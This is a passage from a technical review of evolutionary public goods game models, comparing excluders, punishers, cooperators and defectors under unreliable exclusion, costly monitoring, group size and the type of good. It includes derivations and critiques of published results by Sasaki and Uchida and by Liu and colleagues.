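Even very unreliable exclusion can protect a population of excluders. Suppose a single defector appears in it. The four excluders in its group pay 4 into the pool, which grows to 12, so the defector takes 2.4 if all four fail to stop it. Most excluders never meet a defector and earn 2. The defector does better than they do if 2.4 × (1 − q)⁴ is more than 2, which is the case when q is below about 4.5 per cent. The general condition is

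q < 1 − (n(r − 1)/(r(n − 1)))^(1/(n − 1)).

When q is this low, defectors dominate even if excluding costs nothing.

The required reliability is so low because a defector has to get past four excluders. The required reliability would be higher if their attempts were not independent. For example, if freeriders get in through a gap in the fence that no excluder can close, four excluders stop a defector no more often than one does, and they hold out only if q is above one in six (about 17 per cent).

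Excluders who are just starting out need much more reliability. A lone excluder faces n − 1 defectors, each of whom escapes with probability 1 − q, and has to share the pool with those who do. On average, this leaves the excluder with rc(1 − qⁿ)/(n(1 − q)). Almost all the other defectors never meet an excluder and earn 0, so the lone excluder does better than they do only if

e < c[r(1 − qⁿ)/(n(1 − q)) − 1]/(n − 1).

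This formula follows from Sasaki and Uchida's payoffs, though they do not print it. As q approaches 1, it becomes the limit for perfect exclusion, (r − 1)c/(n − 1). The table gives the limit for the five-player game.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Highest cost per defector at which a lone excluder profits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
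| 50% | 0.04 |
| 40% | none |

If each attempt to exclude a defector fails 10 per cent of the time (q = 0.9), the limit falls by more than a quarter. This is because most of a lone excluder's gain comes from removing the last defector, and all four attempts succeed only 66 per cent of the time. If q is below about 41 per cent, a lone excluder loses money even when excluding is free.

Sasaki and Uchida's illustrations agree with this formula. They set q at 0.5 and tried four costs. At 0.03, excluders displaced defectors from any starting share. At 0.13, 0.18 and 0.28, the contest was bistable, and calculations from their payoffs show that excluders needed starting shares of about 11, 17 and 26 per cent respectively to win. With perfect exclusion, a single excluder could have succeeded at all four costs.

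Very unreliable exclusion can be worse than a moderate fine. At q = 0.2 and a cost of 0.03, excluders need to make up about 27 per cent of the population, while punishers who impose a fine of 0.5 at the same cost need to make up 24.5 per cent.

The reliability of exclusion, q, may also change over time. Sasaki and Uchida expect freeriders to become better at noticing and avoiding ostracism, which could lead to an arms race between exclusion and evasion. In their model, if q fell from 100 to 40 per cent, exclusion could no longer spread from a single excluder, but an established population of excluders could still keep defectors out.

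Excluders might be able to exclude defectors more reliably by paying more. Quan, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of asynchronous exclusion for the evolution of cooperation*, assumed that the cost per defector rises steeply with the chance of success, q, from about 0.25 at q = 0.1 to 0.63 at q = 0.5 and 2 at q = 1. With these costs, a lone excluder among four defectors makes a net loss at every value of q, for any multiplier below 5.

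Their populations still often ended up cooperating, because players could decline the game and live on a fixed income. As in the model of voluntary punishment by Hauert and colleagues, contributors did not have to enter a population of defectors directly. More reliable exclusion (a higher q) cost more, but it reduced the number of combinations of multiplier and fixed income at which the population was likely to end up with only defectors or only nonparticipants.

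### Paying several times for the same freerider

Excluders who take turns, as in *Cooperation induced by random sequential exclusion*, avoid paying for a defector who has already gone. This saves less when exclusion is unreliable, because a second attempt may then be needed. Quan and colleagues calculated the difference. If an excluder acts alongside l others, taking turns reduces its average cost per defector from e to

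e × (1 − (1 − q)^(l + 1)) / ((l + 1)q).

With two excluders and perfect exclusion (q = 1), each pays half the usual cost. Each pays 75 per cent at q = 0.5 and 95 per cent at q = 0.1.

Free scheduling also has a smaller effect on the minimal frequency. It cuts the minimum by about half with perfect exclusion at a cost of 0.8 per defector, but only from 26 to 22 per cent with q = 0.5 and a cost of 0.28.

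Quan and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated populations of 20 people. They compared how likely the population was to end up cooperating when excluders took turns and when they all acted at once. When q was 0.3 or lower, taking turns never raised that probability by more than 10 percentage points. It made a large difference only when exclusion was reliable and the multiplier was 1.5 or 2, and little difference at multipliers of 2.5 and above.

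### Too many freeriders for one person

Chasing people away takes time, so one person may not manage to remove a whole group. If each excluder can remove only one defector, excluders generally cannot spread when they are rare. Sasaki and Uchida give a lone excluder's payoff in this case as rc/(n − 1) − c − e, where r is the multiplier, c the contribution, n the number of players and e the cost of removing a defector. They treat this payoff as always negative, but it can be positive when r lies between n − 1 and n and e is small enough. With five players and a multiplier of 4.5, an excluder who removes one of four defectors gains 0.125c before paying for the removal.

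The limit on how many defectors each excluder can remove matters much less once there is more than one excluder. In Sasaki and Uchida's simulations of established excluders, whose attempts to exclude succeeded half the time, the results were almost the same with and without the limit. In the five-player game with perfect exclusion and a cost of 0.03 per removal, the payoffs imply that excluders need to make up about 12.5 per cent of the population if each can remove one defector, and 1.3 per cent if each can remove two. If each can remove three, one excluder is enough.

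Alternatively, it may take two people to exclude anyone. A lone excluder then pays without achieving anything and ends up at −0.52, the same as a lone punisher. If two or more excluders always succeed, they need to make up about 7.7 per cent of the population.

*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the same difficulty in a different setting. Groups face a shared risk of disaster, which grows with the number of defectors. Some contributors pay extra for protection that covers everyone in the group, including defectors, but it works only if enough of them take part. Making the protection more effective did not help the first protectors, because one person could not activate it, but it could let protectors persist alongside defectors once there were enough protectors. Heavier fines likewise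 help punishers only when there are other punishers in the group.

*Nonlinear Dynamics of Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2026) adds freeriders who pay to exclude other freeriders, and calls them inconsistent moralists. They cannot replace ordinary defectors, because in a group without contributors they pay for exclusion but there is no pool to keep for themselves. Excluders who contribute displace inconsistent moralists whatever share of the population each starts with, since they pay the same for exclusion and earn r − 1 more. Contributing excluders can therefore enter a population more easily when it already has many inconsistent moralists.

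The paper says that inconsistent moralists destabilise defection. But according to its own stability analysis, a population of ordinary defectors resists invasion under the same condition as in Sasaki and Uchida's model, which has no such players. So inconsistent moralists could help excluders only if something else had made them common first.

### Returns that depend on the number of contributors

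According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), the multiplier probably varies with the number of contributors in most natural cases. Larger projects can be more productive per contribution because of economies of scale, or less productive because of diminishing returns. The paper therefore replaces the constant r with a multiplier r(k) that depends on the number of contributors k. It does not include exclusion, but the same change is easy to make in Sasaki and Uchida's model.

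When a lone excluder removes everyone else, its return depends only on its own contribution, so the limit on the cost of excluding each defector becomes (r(1) − 1)c/(n − 1). If the multiplier rises evenly from 1 with one contributor to 3 with five, a lone excluder only recovers its contribution and loses the cost of excluding. Excluders then need to make up 5.7 per cent of the population at a cost of 0.03 per defector, and 44 per cent at a cost of 0.4. With a constant multiplier of 3, one excluder would be enough in both cases.

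Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If a single contribution quadruples in value but five contributions only triple, the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Exclusion therefore starts most easily in projects where the first contribution is the most productive.

Without exclusion, the return that matters can be the one a group gets when everyone contributes. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered finite populations in which payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy. They found that in a population of 100, cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if the multiplier in a group of five contributors exceeds about 5.2. The returns with fewer contributors made no difference.

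This is because each additional contributor changes everyone's share by the difference between two successive returns. In the sum of these differences over all possible numbers of contributors, the intermediate returns cancel. Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result for punishers, except that the return in a group of only punishers also matters. Their result concerns average frequencies over a long period, not whether the first users of a sanction make a net gain.

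### Larger groups

With the multiplier fixed at 3, a lone excluder in a larger group has to remove more people but doesn't gain any more by doing so. Sasaki and Uchida tested groups of four and ten and found that their main results held, but the cost of excluding had to be lower in the larger groups. Their formula gives a maximum cost per defector of 0.67 for groups of four, 0.5 for groups of five and 0.22 for groups of ten.

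*Nonlinear Dynamics of Evolutionary Public Goods Games* states that a lone excluder needs a multiplier above 1 + (n − 1)e, where n is the group size and e is the cost of removing each defector. If e is 0.25, the multiplier must exceed 2 in a group of five, 3.25 in a group of ten and 25.75 in a group of 100. In one of the paper's examples, with five players and the same cost, the multiplier is only 1.6, so excluders need 40 per cent of the population.

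Larger groups also require more reliable exclusion. The table compares a fixed multiplier with one that grows in proportion to group size. The reliability columns show how often exclusion attempts must succeed for a lone excluder to profit when excluding is free.

| Group size | Cost limit, r = 3 | Lowest reliability, r = 3 | Cost limit, r = 0.6n | Lowest reliability, r = 0.6n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
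| 5 | 0.50 | 41% | 0.50 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 71% | 0.56 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 97% | 0.60 | 40% |

With a multiplier of 3, the excluder's contribution of 1 becomes a pool of 3, and the excluder needs a share of at least 1 to recover its contribution. This requires that, on average, fewer than three defectors escape exclusion, whether the group started with four or 99.

Although a larger group makes exclusion harder to start, beyond about five members it makes established exclusion easier to defend, because more people can stop each defector. In a population of excluders with groups of 100, each attempt at exclusion needs to succeed only 0.4 per cent of the time to keep defectors from spreading, provided the attempts are independent.

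If the multiplier grows with the group, most of the difficulty disappears. A multiplier of 0.6n keeps the net cost of contributing at 0.4, and the limit on the cost of excluding rises slightly with group size, towards 0.6. But in a group of 100, a lone excluder would then turn a contribution of 1 into 60 and keep all of it. This is hard to believe for a good that people divide among themselves, such as a catch of fish, because a day's fishing does not produce twenty times as many fish when the group is twenty times as large.

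A contribution is more likely to gain value as the group grows if everyone can enjoy it in full. A concert, for example, is worth more in total when more people hear it, but excluding some listeners does not give the others more music.

### Goods that everyone enjoys at once

The advantage of excluders over punishers depends on the kind of good. When members divide a good, such as a harvest or a catch of fish, each gets more if fewer people share it. A ticket or a password may make exclusion easy for a jointly enjoyed good, such as a concert or a film library, but it leaves nothing extra for those who remain, because each member gets the same however many others benefit.

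Sasaki and Uchida's example of suspended driving licences fits the model less well than their comparison with a pie. A pie is divided among the people who share it, but taking one driver off the road does little for the others unless the road is congested.

The model can describe a jointly enjoyed good if each contribution provides rc/n, or 0.6 in the example, to every person with access. The five members' payoffs are then the same as with a divided good until someone is excluded.

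In a group of k excluders and n − k defectors where exclusion always succeeds, each excluder receives krc/n from the good, pays c to contribute and pays e for each defector. Each defector gets nothing, but would have received krc/n without exclusion. If the k contributors were punishers instead, each defector would keep krc/n and pay k fines. If each fine were rc/n, the defector would again end up with nothing. The contributors' payoffs would also be the same in both cases if fining cost as much as excluding.

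In a population of excluders and defectors, perfect exclusion from a jointly enjoyed good is equivalent to punishment with a fine of rc/n. This follows from Sasaki and Uchida's assumptions, but they did not publish it as a result. A lone excluder therefore fails for the same reasons as a lone punisher. In the example, it receives 0.6 from its own contribution and ends up with −0.52 after excluding four defectors at 0.03 each. It would end up with −0.40 even if exclusion were free.

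The punishers' formula for the minimal frequency, with rc/n in place of the fine, becomes

z* = (σ + (n − 1)e) / ((n − 1)(rc/n + e)).

The next table compares the minimal frequency of excluders for the two kinds of good.

| Cost per defector (e) | Divided good | Jointly enjoyed good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16.7% |
| 0.03 | none | 20.6% |
| 0.4 | none | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 80.8% |

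With a jointly enjoyed good, as with a divided one, perfect exclusion always protects excluders once they are common. The contest between excluders and defectors over a jointly enjoyed good is then always bistable, meaning that whichever strategy is common resists the other. When exclusion can fail, excluders need the same minimum reliability of 4.5 per cent for both kinds of good, because a defector who gets past four excluders takes 2.4 from either.

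If the good is not divided, and fining and excluding cost the same per defector, punishers need a smaller share of the population than excluders whenever the fine is above 0.6. With a divided good, a fine of 0.6 is never enough to give punishers this advantage.

Exclusion from a jointly enjoyed good is also wasteful. The earlier group of one sanctioner, two cooperators and two defectors kept a total of 5.94 after excluding the defectors from a divided good and 4.94 after fining them 0.5 each. If the good is jointly enjoyed, exclusion leaves the group with only 2.34, because nobody receives the 3.6 that the defectors lose.

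In this group, a single excluder lowers each defector's payoff by 1.8, because the defector loses the benefit of the two cooperators' contributions as well as the excluder's own. A single punisher with a fine of 0.6 would lower it by only 0.6. Exclusion is equivalent to that fine only when every contributor is an excluder.

### Published models of goods for contributors only

Later models of exclusion have often kept a good that is divided among the players who remain. In *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2017), an excluder always receives r − 1 before paying for exclusion, however few people are left to contribute. The same is true in *Nonlinear Dynamics of Evolutionary Public Goods Games*.

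Biology has a close counterpart to the jointly enjoyed case. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in spatially structured populations* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2015) compares public goods, which everyone can use, with "club goods", which only contributors can use. Its example of a club good is a cooperative hunt that benefits only the animals that take part, without any of them having to spend effort keeping the others out.

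In their model, each individual contributes with a certain probability. If individuals are unrelated and each contribution costs c and gives every contributor a benefit b, contributing spreads in groups of n only when that probability starts above (c − b)/((n − 1)b). With a cost of 1, a benefit of 0.6 and groups of five, this threshold is 16.7 per cent, the same as the minimal frequency for free exclusion in the table above.

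Peña and colleagues also considered returns that change with each contribution. If each contribution adds 70 per cent as much as the one before, their payoffs give a minimum of about 27 per cent. If each adds 25 per cent more than the one before, the minimum is about 13 per cent. A lone contributor still puts in 1 and gets back 0.6 in both cases.

Their most surprising result for this comparison is that relatedness lowers the minimum for a club good but never removes it. In evolutionary models, a behaviour that is costly to the individual can spread if it helps relatives, because relatives tend to share it. Peña and colleagues measure relatedness with a coefficient that also allows for competition between neighbours. With the numbers above, contributing to an ordinary public good spreads from a few individuals once this coefficient exceeds about 0.17, but at 0.2 a club good still has a minimum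 of 14 per cent.

The first contributor to a club good cannot help its relatives, because they do not contribute and so have no access to the good. Exclusion can therefore prevent cooperation from starting among relatives who would have cooperated without it.

Many real goods lie between the two kinds. A shared workshop has tools that only one person can use at a time and a heated room that everyone can enjoy. Suppose that a fraction of each contribution's value is divided among the members and the rest is enjoyed jointly. A lone excluder in the five-player game gains only from the divided part. It makes a profit if this part is more than about 22 per cent of the total when exclusion costs 0.03 per defector, or more than 83 per cent when it costs 0.4.

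## Can cooperators who do not sanction undermine excluders?

So far, sanctioners have competed only with defectors. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out that cooperators, who leave the sanctioning to others, can gradually displace punishers and so let freeriders return. This happens to punishers in Sasaki and Uchida's model. Excluders avoid it if spotting defectors doesn't reduce their payoff. But if monitoring reduces their payoff even when everyone contributes, cooperators displace them and the population's mix of strategies cycles.

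The mix of cooperators, defectors and sanctioners in a population can be drawn as a point in a triangle. At each corner everyone uses the same strategy, along each side there are two strategies, and inside there are all three. On the side with cooperators and defectors, defectors displace cooperators. On the side with defectors and sanctioners, the two compete as in the previous sections. The third side has only cooperators and sanctioners, so there is nobody to sanction and both types earn 2 in the five-player example. Any mixture of them therefore stays the same until a few defectors appear.

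### How cooperators wear punishers down

A defector saves the net cost of contributing, σ, but pays fines that average β(n − 1)z, where β is the fine from each punisher and z is the punishers' share of the population. Defectors therefore die out when they are rare and z is above σ/((n − 1)β). This threshold is 20 per cent when β is 0.5.

While defectors are present, however, punishers pay to fine them and cooperators do not. If 1 per cent of the population switches to defection when half of the contributors are punishers, the punishers' share of contributors falls by about 0.05 percentage points before the defectors disappear. If only a quarter are punishers, it falls by about 0.2 points, because the defectors pay less in fines and take longer to disappear. Nothing in the model raises the share again, so it eventually drops below 20 per cent and defectors take over.

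Sasaki and Uchida also simulated this with 10,000 players who all started as punishers. At each update, the chosen player had a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a defector at random. The chances of becoming a cooperator or a punisher were 0.001 per cent each in one run and 0.1 per cent each in another. In both runs, cooperators slowly replaced the punishers, and then defectors quickly replaced everyone.

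A fine of 5 would lower the critical share from 20 to 2 per cent and slow the decline, but the decline would stop only if punishing cost nothing.

*The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* finds the same weakness in a wider family of models. In these models, cooperation cannot last if people reward or punish others only for whether they contribute, and not for whether they reward and punish. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, found that a multiplier that rises with the share of contributors partly reduces the problem under some conditions.

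### Why excluders hold their ground

Excluders protect a mixed population even when they are a small part of it. Suppose that exclusion never fails, and compare a cooperator with a defector who has the same four co-players. If at least one of the four is an excluder, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 0. If none is, the defector earns 0.4 more than the cooperator. With excluders at a share z, the chance that none of the four is an excluder is (1 − z)⁴, so cooperating pays better when

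2 × (1 − (1 − z)⁴) > 0.4 × (1 − z)⁴.

This holds when z is above a threshold, z₀, of about 4.5 per cent. The formula for z₀ is the same as for the minimum reliability of exclusion in a population of only excluders, because a defector faces the same risk of exclusion in both cases. The risk is the same whether each of four contributors has a 4.5 per cent chance of being an excluder who never fails, or all four are excluders who each succeed 4.5 per cent of the time.

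Whether the excluders' share stays above z₀ depends on how they do against cooperators. An excluder pays e for each defector in the group. A cooperator pays nothing, but loses rc/n, or 0.6, for each defector who stays. Removing a particular defector only makes a difference if none of the other three co-players is an excluder, which has a probability of (1 − z)³. Excluders therefore earn more than cooperators when

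(rc/n)(1 − z)^(n − 2) > e,

which is the case when their share is below

z₁ = 1 − (ne/(rc))^(1/(n − 2)).

At a cost of 0.03 per defector, z₁ is about 63 per cent. The number of defectors affects how fast the excluders' share changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

```
            all cooperators          all sanctioners
punishers   ········│←──←──←──←──←──←──←──←──←──←──←
                    20%
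excluders   ··│──→──→──→──→──→──→──→─●←──←──←──←──←─
              4.5%                   63%
```

The arrows show how the sanctioners' share changes each time a few defectors appear and die out. In the dotted part of each line, the defectors spread instead.

The occasional defectors who undermine punishers therefore keep excluders in the population. Each appearance of defectors raises the excluders' share if it is below 63 per cent and lowers it if it is above. When Sasaki and Uchida simulated exclusion with the same two sets of mutation rates, cooperators replaced some of the excluders once the defectors had gone, and the population settled near this mixture.

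When exclusion costs more, the population settles at a lower share of excluders.

| Cost per defector (e) | Share at which excluders settle |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 6% |

In groups of ten with the same multiplier of 3, excluders settle at only 25 per cent when the cost is 0.03, because each group is more likely to contain another excluder.

### Behind in every group, ahead on average

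Excluders can gain on cooperators because they can earn more on average over all groups. Within any group that contains both types, however, each cooperator earns 0.03 more than each excluder for every defector present.

In a population of 40 per cent cooperators, 20 per cent defectors and 40 per cent excluders, an excluder always removes the defectors from its group, so it earns 2 minus the cost of excluding, or about 1.98 on average. A cooperator has an excluder among its four co-players 87 per cent of the time, and then earns the full 2. In the other 13 per cent of cases, nobody removes the defectors, and the cooperator earns only 1.2 on average. Overall, it averages about 1.90.

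This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a ranking that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. It can happen here because cooperators are more likely than excluders to be in a group with no excluder. Punishers get no such benefit, since a fine doesn't increase anyone's share. The payoffs of a punisher and a cooperator with the same co-players differ only by the cost of fining, so punishers also do worse on average.

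### Where the protection ends

As the cost of exclusion rises, z₁ falls, while z₀ stays at 4.5 per cent. The two are equal at a cost of about 0.52 per defector. Above that cost, cooperators reduce the excluders' share below z₀ before the excluders regain any advantage, and defectors take over.

A lone excluder among defectors makes a profit only if the cost of exclusion is below 0.5. With perfect exclusion, the highest cost at which excluders can hold out against cooperators is always above the highest cost at which a single excluder can spread, whatever the group size and multiplier. This follows from Sasaki and Uchida's formulas, though they do not state it. Excluders who can displace defectors without a minimum share can therefore also hold out against cooperators. At costs between 0.5 and 0.52, excluders need a minimum share to displace defectors, but once established they can survive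 alongside cooperators.

Unreliable exclusion widens this gap. If each attempt succeeds half the time, a lone excluder profits only at costs below 0.04, but excluders can hold out against cooperators at costs up to about 0.26. The next table shows shares calculated by the same reasoning for the four costs in Sasaki and Uchida's illustrations, in a population with very few defectors.

| Cost per defector, q = 0.5 | Minimum share to displace defectors | Share at which excluders settle among cooperators |
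|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | none | 100% |
| 0.13 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.18 | 17% | 31% |
| 0.28 | 26% | defectors take over |

Their simulations had the same outcomes. At a cost of 0.03, a population that started with 10 per cent excluders and 90 per cent cooperators ended up with excluders only. The other three simulations started with excluders only. At costs of 0.13 and 0.18, cooperators replaced some of the excluders, and the mixture then remained stable. At 0.28, cooperators kept spreading until defectors were able to spread too.

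At a cost of 0.03, excluders make up 100 per cent of the population when exclusion is unreliable, compared with 63 per cent when it is perfect. A second or third excluder in the group is worth having when attempts to exclude often fail.

Excluders' protection from being undermined by cooperators also depends on the type of good. If the good is jointly enjoyed, removing a defector no longer brings a gain of 0.6, so excluders decline relative to cooperators each time defectors appear, just as punishers do. Once excluders make up less than 4.5 per cent of the population, defectors spread, and a lone excluder cannot displace them.

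Finally, defectors have to keep appearing, because without them nothing moves the excluders' share towards 63 per cent, and in a finite population it can drift below 4.5 per cent by chance. If the good is divided and exclusion is cheap and reliable, this drop is temporary, because a single new excluder can start the recovery.

### Excluding the cooperators as well

Excluders could also exclude cooperators for not helping to exclude defectors. Sasaki and Uchida tested this with second-order excluders, who remove both cooperators and defectors whenever defectors are present. Exclusion always succeeded and cost 0.03 or 0.28 per person removed. The simulations started with only second-order excluders, but ordinary excluders replaced them, and cooperators then replaced some of the ordinary excluders. The population settled in the same kind of mixture as before.

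Sasaki and Uchida call these results preliminary and conclude that second-order exclusion can be redundant. This is probably because ordinary excluders share in any gain from removing cooperators without giving up any of their own payoff to remove them. They free-ride on second-order excluders as cooperators free-ride on ordinary excluders, but the population can keep defectors out without second-order excluders.

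### When watching for defectors costs something

All of this assumes that excluders pay only when there is someone to exclude. Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that their result requires detecting freeriders to cost little or nothing, as in a team whose members can see each other work. If monitoring has a cost, cooperators earn more than excluders when everyone contributes, and full cooperation is no longer stable. Sasaki and Uchida compare the problem to potluck parties, where people often take turns hosting because otherwise nobody would host.

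The 2018 model by Liu and colleagues includes such a cost, τ. At their values of 0.4 per defector for exclusion and 0.1 for monitoring, each strategy in the five-player game displaces one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors:

- Excluders displace defectors, because even a lone excluder earns 0.3 while defectors earn 0.
- Cooperators displace excluders, because they earn 2 instead of 1.9 when nobody defects.
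- Defectors displace cooperators, because they save the net cost of 0.4.

When punishers pay for monitoring, they earn less than cooperators even if nobody defects, so cooperators displace them. In the same example, where the fine and the cost of imposing it are both 0.4, the only stable outcome is a population of defectors.

The cycle requires that a lone excluder can still profit, so e(n − 1) + τ must be less than c(r − 1). Otherwise, cooperators replace any established excluders, defectors replace the cooperators, and the process stops there.

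### Does the cycle settle down?

To find out whether the swings grow or shrink, Liu and colleagues examined the dynamics near each corner of the triangle, where almost everyone uses one strategy. One of the two rare strategies spreads there and the other declines. Their growth rates are the eigenvalues of the equations at that corner.

| Almost everyone is | Strategy that grows | Strategy that shrinks | Ratio of shrinking to growing |
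|---|---|---|---|
| an excluder | cooperators, at 0.1 | defectors, at 1.9 | 19 |
| a cooperator | defectors, at 0.4 | excluders, at 0.1 | 0.25 |
| a defector | excluders, at 0.3 | cooperators, at 0.4 | 1.33 |

The population stays near a corner until the growing strategy has become common. Meanwhile, the shrinking strategy becomes rarer, and it will need longer to recover when its turn comes. The product of the three ratios shows how this adds up over a full lap. If it is above 1, each lap brings the population closer to the edge of the triangle. Here it is about 6.3, and in general it is

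(c(r − 1) − τ) / (c(r − 1) − τ − (n − 1)e),

which is above 1 whenever exclusion has a cost. Eventually, each visit to a corner lasts about 6.3 times as long as the previous one. A strategy that falls to 1 per cent of the population in one lap would fall below one in a trillion in the next.

Liu and colleagues also report a stable limit cycle inside the triangle, meaning a single closed loop that nearby populations approach. The two findings could both be true if a third, unstable loop lay between the other two, but the proof of the limit cycle in their appendix does not work. They try to construct a ring-shaped region that the population can enter but never leave. The inner edge of the ring surrounds a rest point at about 75 per cent cooperators, 20 per cent defectors and 4.5 per cent excluders, where all three strategies earn the same. The population does move away from this point, as the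 proof requires.

The problem is at the region's outer edge, part of which is a line where excluders make up a small fixed share of the population. The proof requires that share to increase everywhere on the line, but according to the appendix's formula, it increases only where defectors make up more than about 25 per cent of the population. Where most people cooperate, excluders decline and the population leaves the region.

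There is no closed loop. We can show this by writing the equations in terms of the excluders' share z and the cooperators' share ε of everyone else, as Liu and colleagues do for pool exclusion. Dividing both equations by ε(1 − ε)z(1 − z) changes how fast the population moves but not its path. The divergence of the resulting flow is (n − 1)e/ε, which is always positive, so any area that moves with the flow expands. The area inside a closed loop would stay constant, so no such loop can exist (the Bendixson–Dulac criterion).

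The population therefore spirals outwards from the rest point and approaches the edge of the triangle. Its swings at first grow by about 31 per cent per turn. The oscillations that Liu and colleagues plotted must be part of such a spiral. The same calculation rules out the limit cycle they report for their 2022 model with repeated rounds.

A smaller error in the 2018 appendix is that one formula has 1 where the exclusion cost should be. This would make the rest point a saddle, which no path could circle. The 2022 paper has the correct formula, under which paths spiral outward from the rest point.

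### Mistakes can calm the cycle

A strategy with a share of one in a trillion can recover in the equations, but in a real population it would be gone and could return only if someone tried it again. The 2022 model by Liu and colleagues includes such random switching, or mutation. Its game lasts five rounds on average, and excluders remove defectors in the second round. The population kept oscillating when the mutation rate was one in 100 million, but the three strategies settled into a stable mixture when it was one in 10,000 or more.

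In populations of 100 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent, cooperators were common most of the time and there were usually enough excluders to keep defectors out. When mutations were extremely rare and individuals reliably copied whoever earned more, the population spent a third of its time with each strategy.

A steady supply of defectors can help excluders recover the cost of monitoring. Suppose mistakes keep 5 per cent of the population defecting and exclusion costs 0.03 per defector. With a monitoring cost of 0.01, excluders earn as much as cooperators when excluders make up about 49 per cent of the population. With a monitoring cost of 0.1, this happens at only 4 per cent, slightly below the share of excluders needed for cooperators to earn more than defectors.

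### Pool exclusion and closed orbits

For pool excluders, Liu and colleagues set the fixed fee at 0.4 and kept the monitoring cost at 0.1, so a pool excluder always earns 1.5. The three strategies still displace one another in the same order, but the product of the three ratios is now exactly 1. A pool excluder's costs stay the same throughout, whereas a peer excluder's costs are highest when defectors are most common, which slows the peer excluders' return.

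As a result, the swings neither grow nor shrink. The population follows a closed orbit whose size depends on where it started, and a disturbance moves it to another orbit. The discussion in the 2018 paper calls these orbits limit cycles, but limit cycles are isolated, and here closed orbits fill the whole triangle. On every orbit, defectors make up, on average, a quarter of the players who do not pay the fee.

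Chance would gradually move a finite population from one orbit to another until a strategy died out. In the 2017 model by Liu and colleagues, which has finite populations and rare mutations, cooperators, defectors and pool excluders also replace one another in a cycle.

### Fining a few and excluding many

Sanctioners can also combine fines with exclusion. Liu and colleagues give the example of an environmental agency that fines firms for illegal pollution, but makes them suspend operations if too many of them pollute. In their model, switching players fine defectors if the number in the group is below a threshold and exclude them otherwise. Switching players always pay a monitoring cost of 0.1. The fine, the cost of fining and the cost of excluding are each 0.4.

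With a threshold of five, switching players never exclude anyone, and defectors take over. With a threshold of zero, switching players always exclude, and the population cycles. Liu and colleagues found that all three strategies can coexist in a stable mixture at thresholds from one to three for peer sanctions and from one to four for pool sanctions. Lower thresholds led to more cooperation. With peer sanctions, defectors were the largest group at thresholds of two or more, but cooperators outnumbered them at a threshold of one.

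The result for a threshold of one is doubtful, because the payoff formulas count only the defectors among a player's co-players. In a group with one defector, the count is one for each contributor, who earns as much as if the defector had been excluded, but zero for the defector, who still gets a share of the pool and pays only the fines. If the formulas used the same count for everyone in the group, every defector would be excluded at a threshold of one, as at a threshold of zero, and the population would cycle.

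Stable coexistence is also possible without this error. If every player counts all the defectors in the group, and peer sanctioners fine a single defector but exclude two or more, the equations still have a stable mixture of about 45 per cent cooperators, just under 50 per cent defectors and 6 per cent switching players.

The mixture is stable because defecting becomes less attractive as it becomes more common. A lone defector is only fined, but several defectors in the same group lose everything. With pure exclusion, whether defectors earn more than cooperators depends only on the share of excluders, so nothing dampens the swings. However, nearly half of the population in this example continues to freeride in the stable mixture.

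## Which sanction wins when punishers and excluders compete directly?

Most of the comparisons so far have tested one sanction at a time against freeriders. The 2017 model by Liu and colleagues puts punishers and excluders into the same population. Excluders come out ahead in every pairing, but not under all conditions. Peer punishers do better than peer excluders if people copy success only weakly and fines are heavy, and peer excluders lose their lead if excluding costs too much. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that exclusion is "always a more effective way to control free-riders" is therefore too strong.

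### What a small population changes

The model has 100 players, who meet in random groups of five. The multiplier is 3 and a contribution is 1, as in the running example. At each update, one player looks at another and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ is the player's own payoff, πⱼ is the other's, and κ is the strength of selection. At κ = 0, players copy each other half the time, whatever they earn. If the other player earns 1 more, the chance of copying is 52 per cent at κ = 0.1 and 73 per cent at κ = 1. As κ grows without limit, players always copy someone who earns more and never copy someone who earns less.

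Under this rule, a strategy can spread by luck and a better one can die out. A single defector among 99 cooperators has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the population at κ = 0, the same as any other single player. By the model's formula, that chance rises to 4 per cent at κ = 0.1, 35 per cent at κ = 1 and 99 per cent at κ = 10.

Players also switch to a random strategy once in a million updates. As in Hauert and colleagues' model of voluntary punishment, this is rare enough that all players nearly always use the same strategy. We can then ask what fraction of the time the population uses each strategy, instead of which starting shares lead to which outcome. Liu and colleagues calculated these long-run fractions from the chance that a single newcomer of each type replaces each established strategy.

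### Who gets the population out of defection

In the main runs, sanctions cost 0.4 and fines are also 0.4. Peer sanctioners pay the cost for each defector, while pool sanctioners pay it once as a fixed fee. Liu and colleagues ran each contest with and without the option to stay out of the game for an income of 1. Each contest also includes cooperators and defectors. The table gives the shares of time for 100 players under the strongest selection, calculated from their formulas.

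| Contest | With the option to stay out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer excluders against peer punishers | 59% to 39% | 65% to 33% |
| Pool excluders against pool punishers | 25% to 6% | 33% to 0.3% |
| Peer excluders against pool excluders | 97% to 0.3% | 98% to 0.3% |
| Peer excluders against peer punishers, with both pool sanctions also present | 56% to 42% | 59% to 39% |

Peer excluders outnumber peer punishers by about 1.5 to 1 when players can stay out of the game, and 2 to 1 when they can't. This lead doesn't come from direct competition between the two types, because in a population of only excluders and punishers, nobody defects, nobody is sanctioned and everyone earns 2. Either type can then replace the other only by luck, with a chance of 1 in 100.

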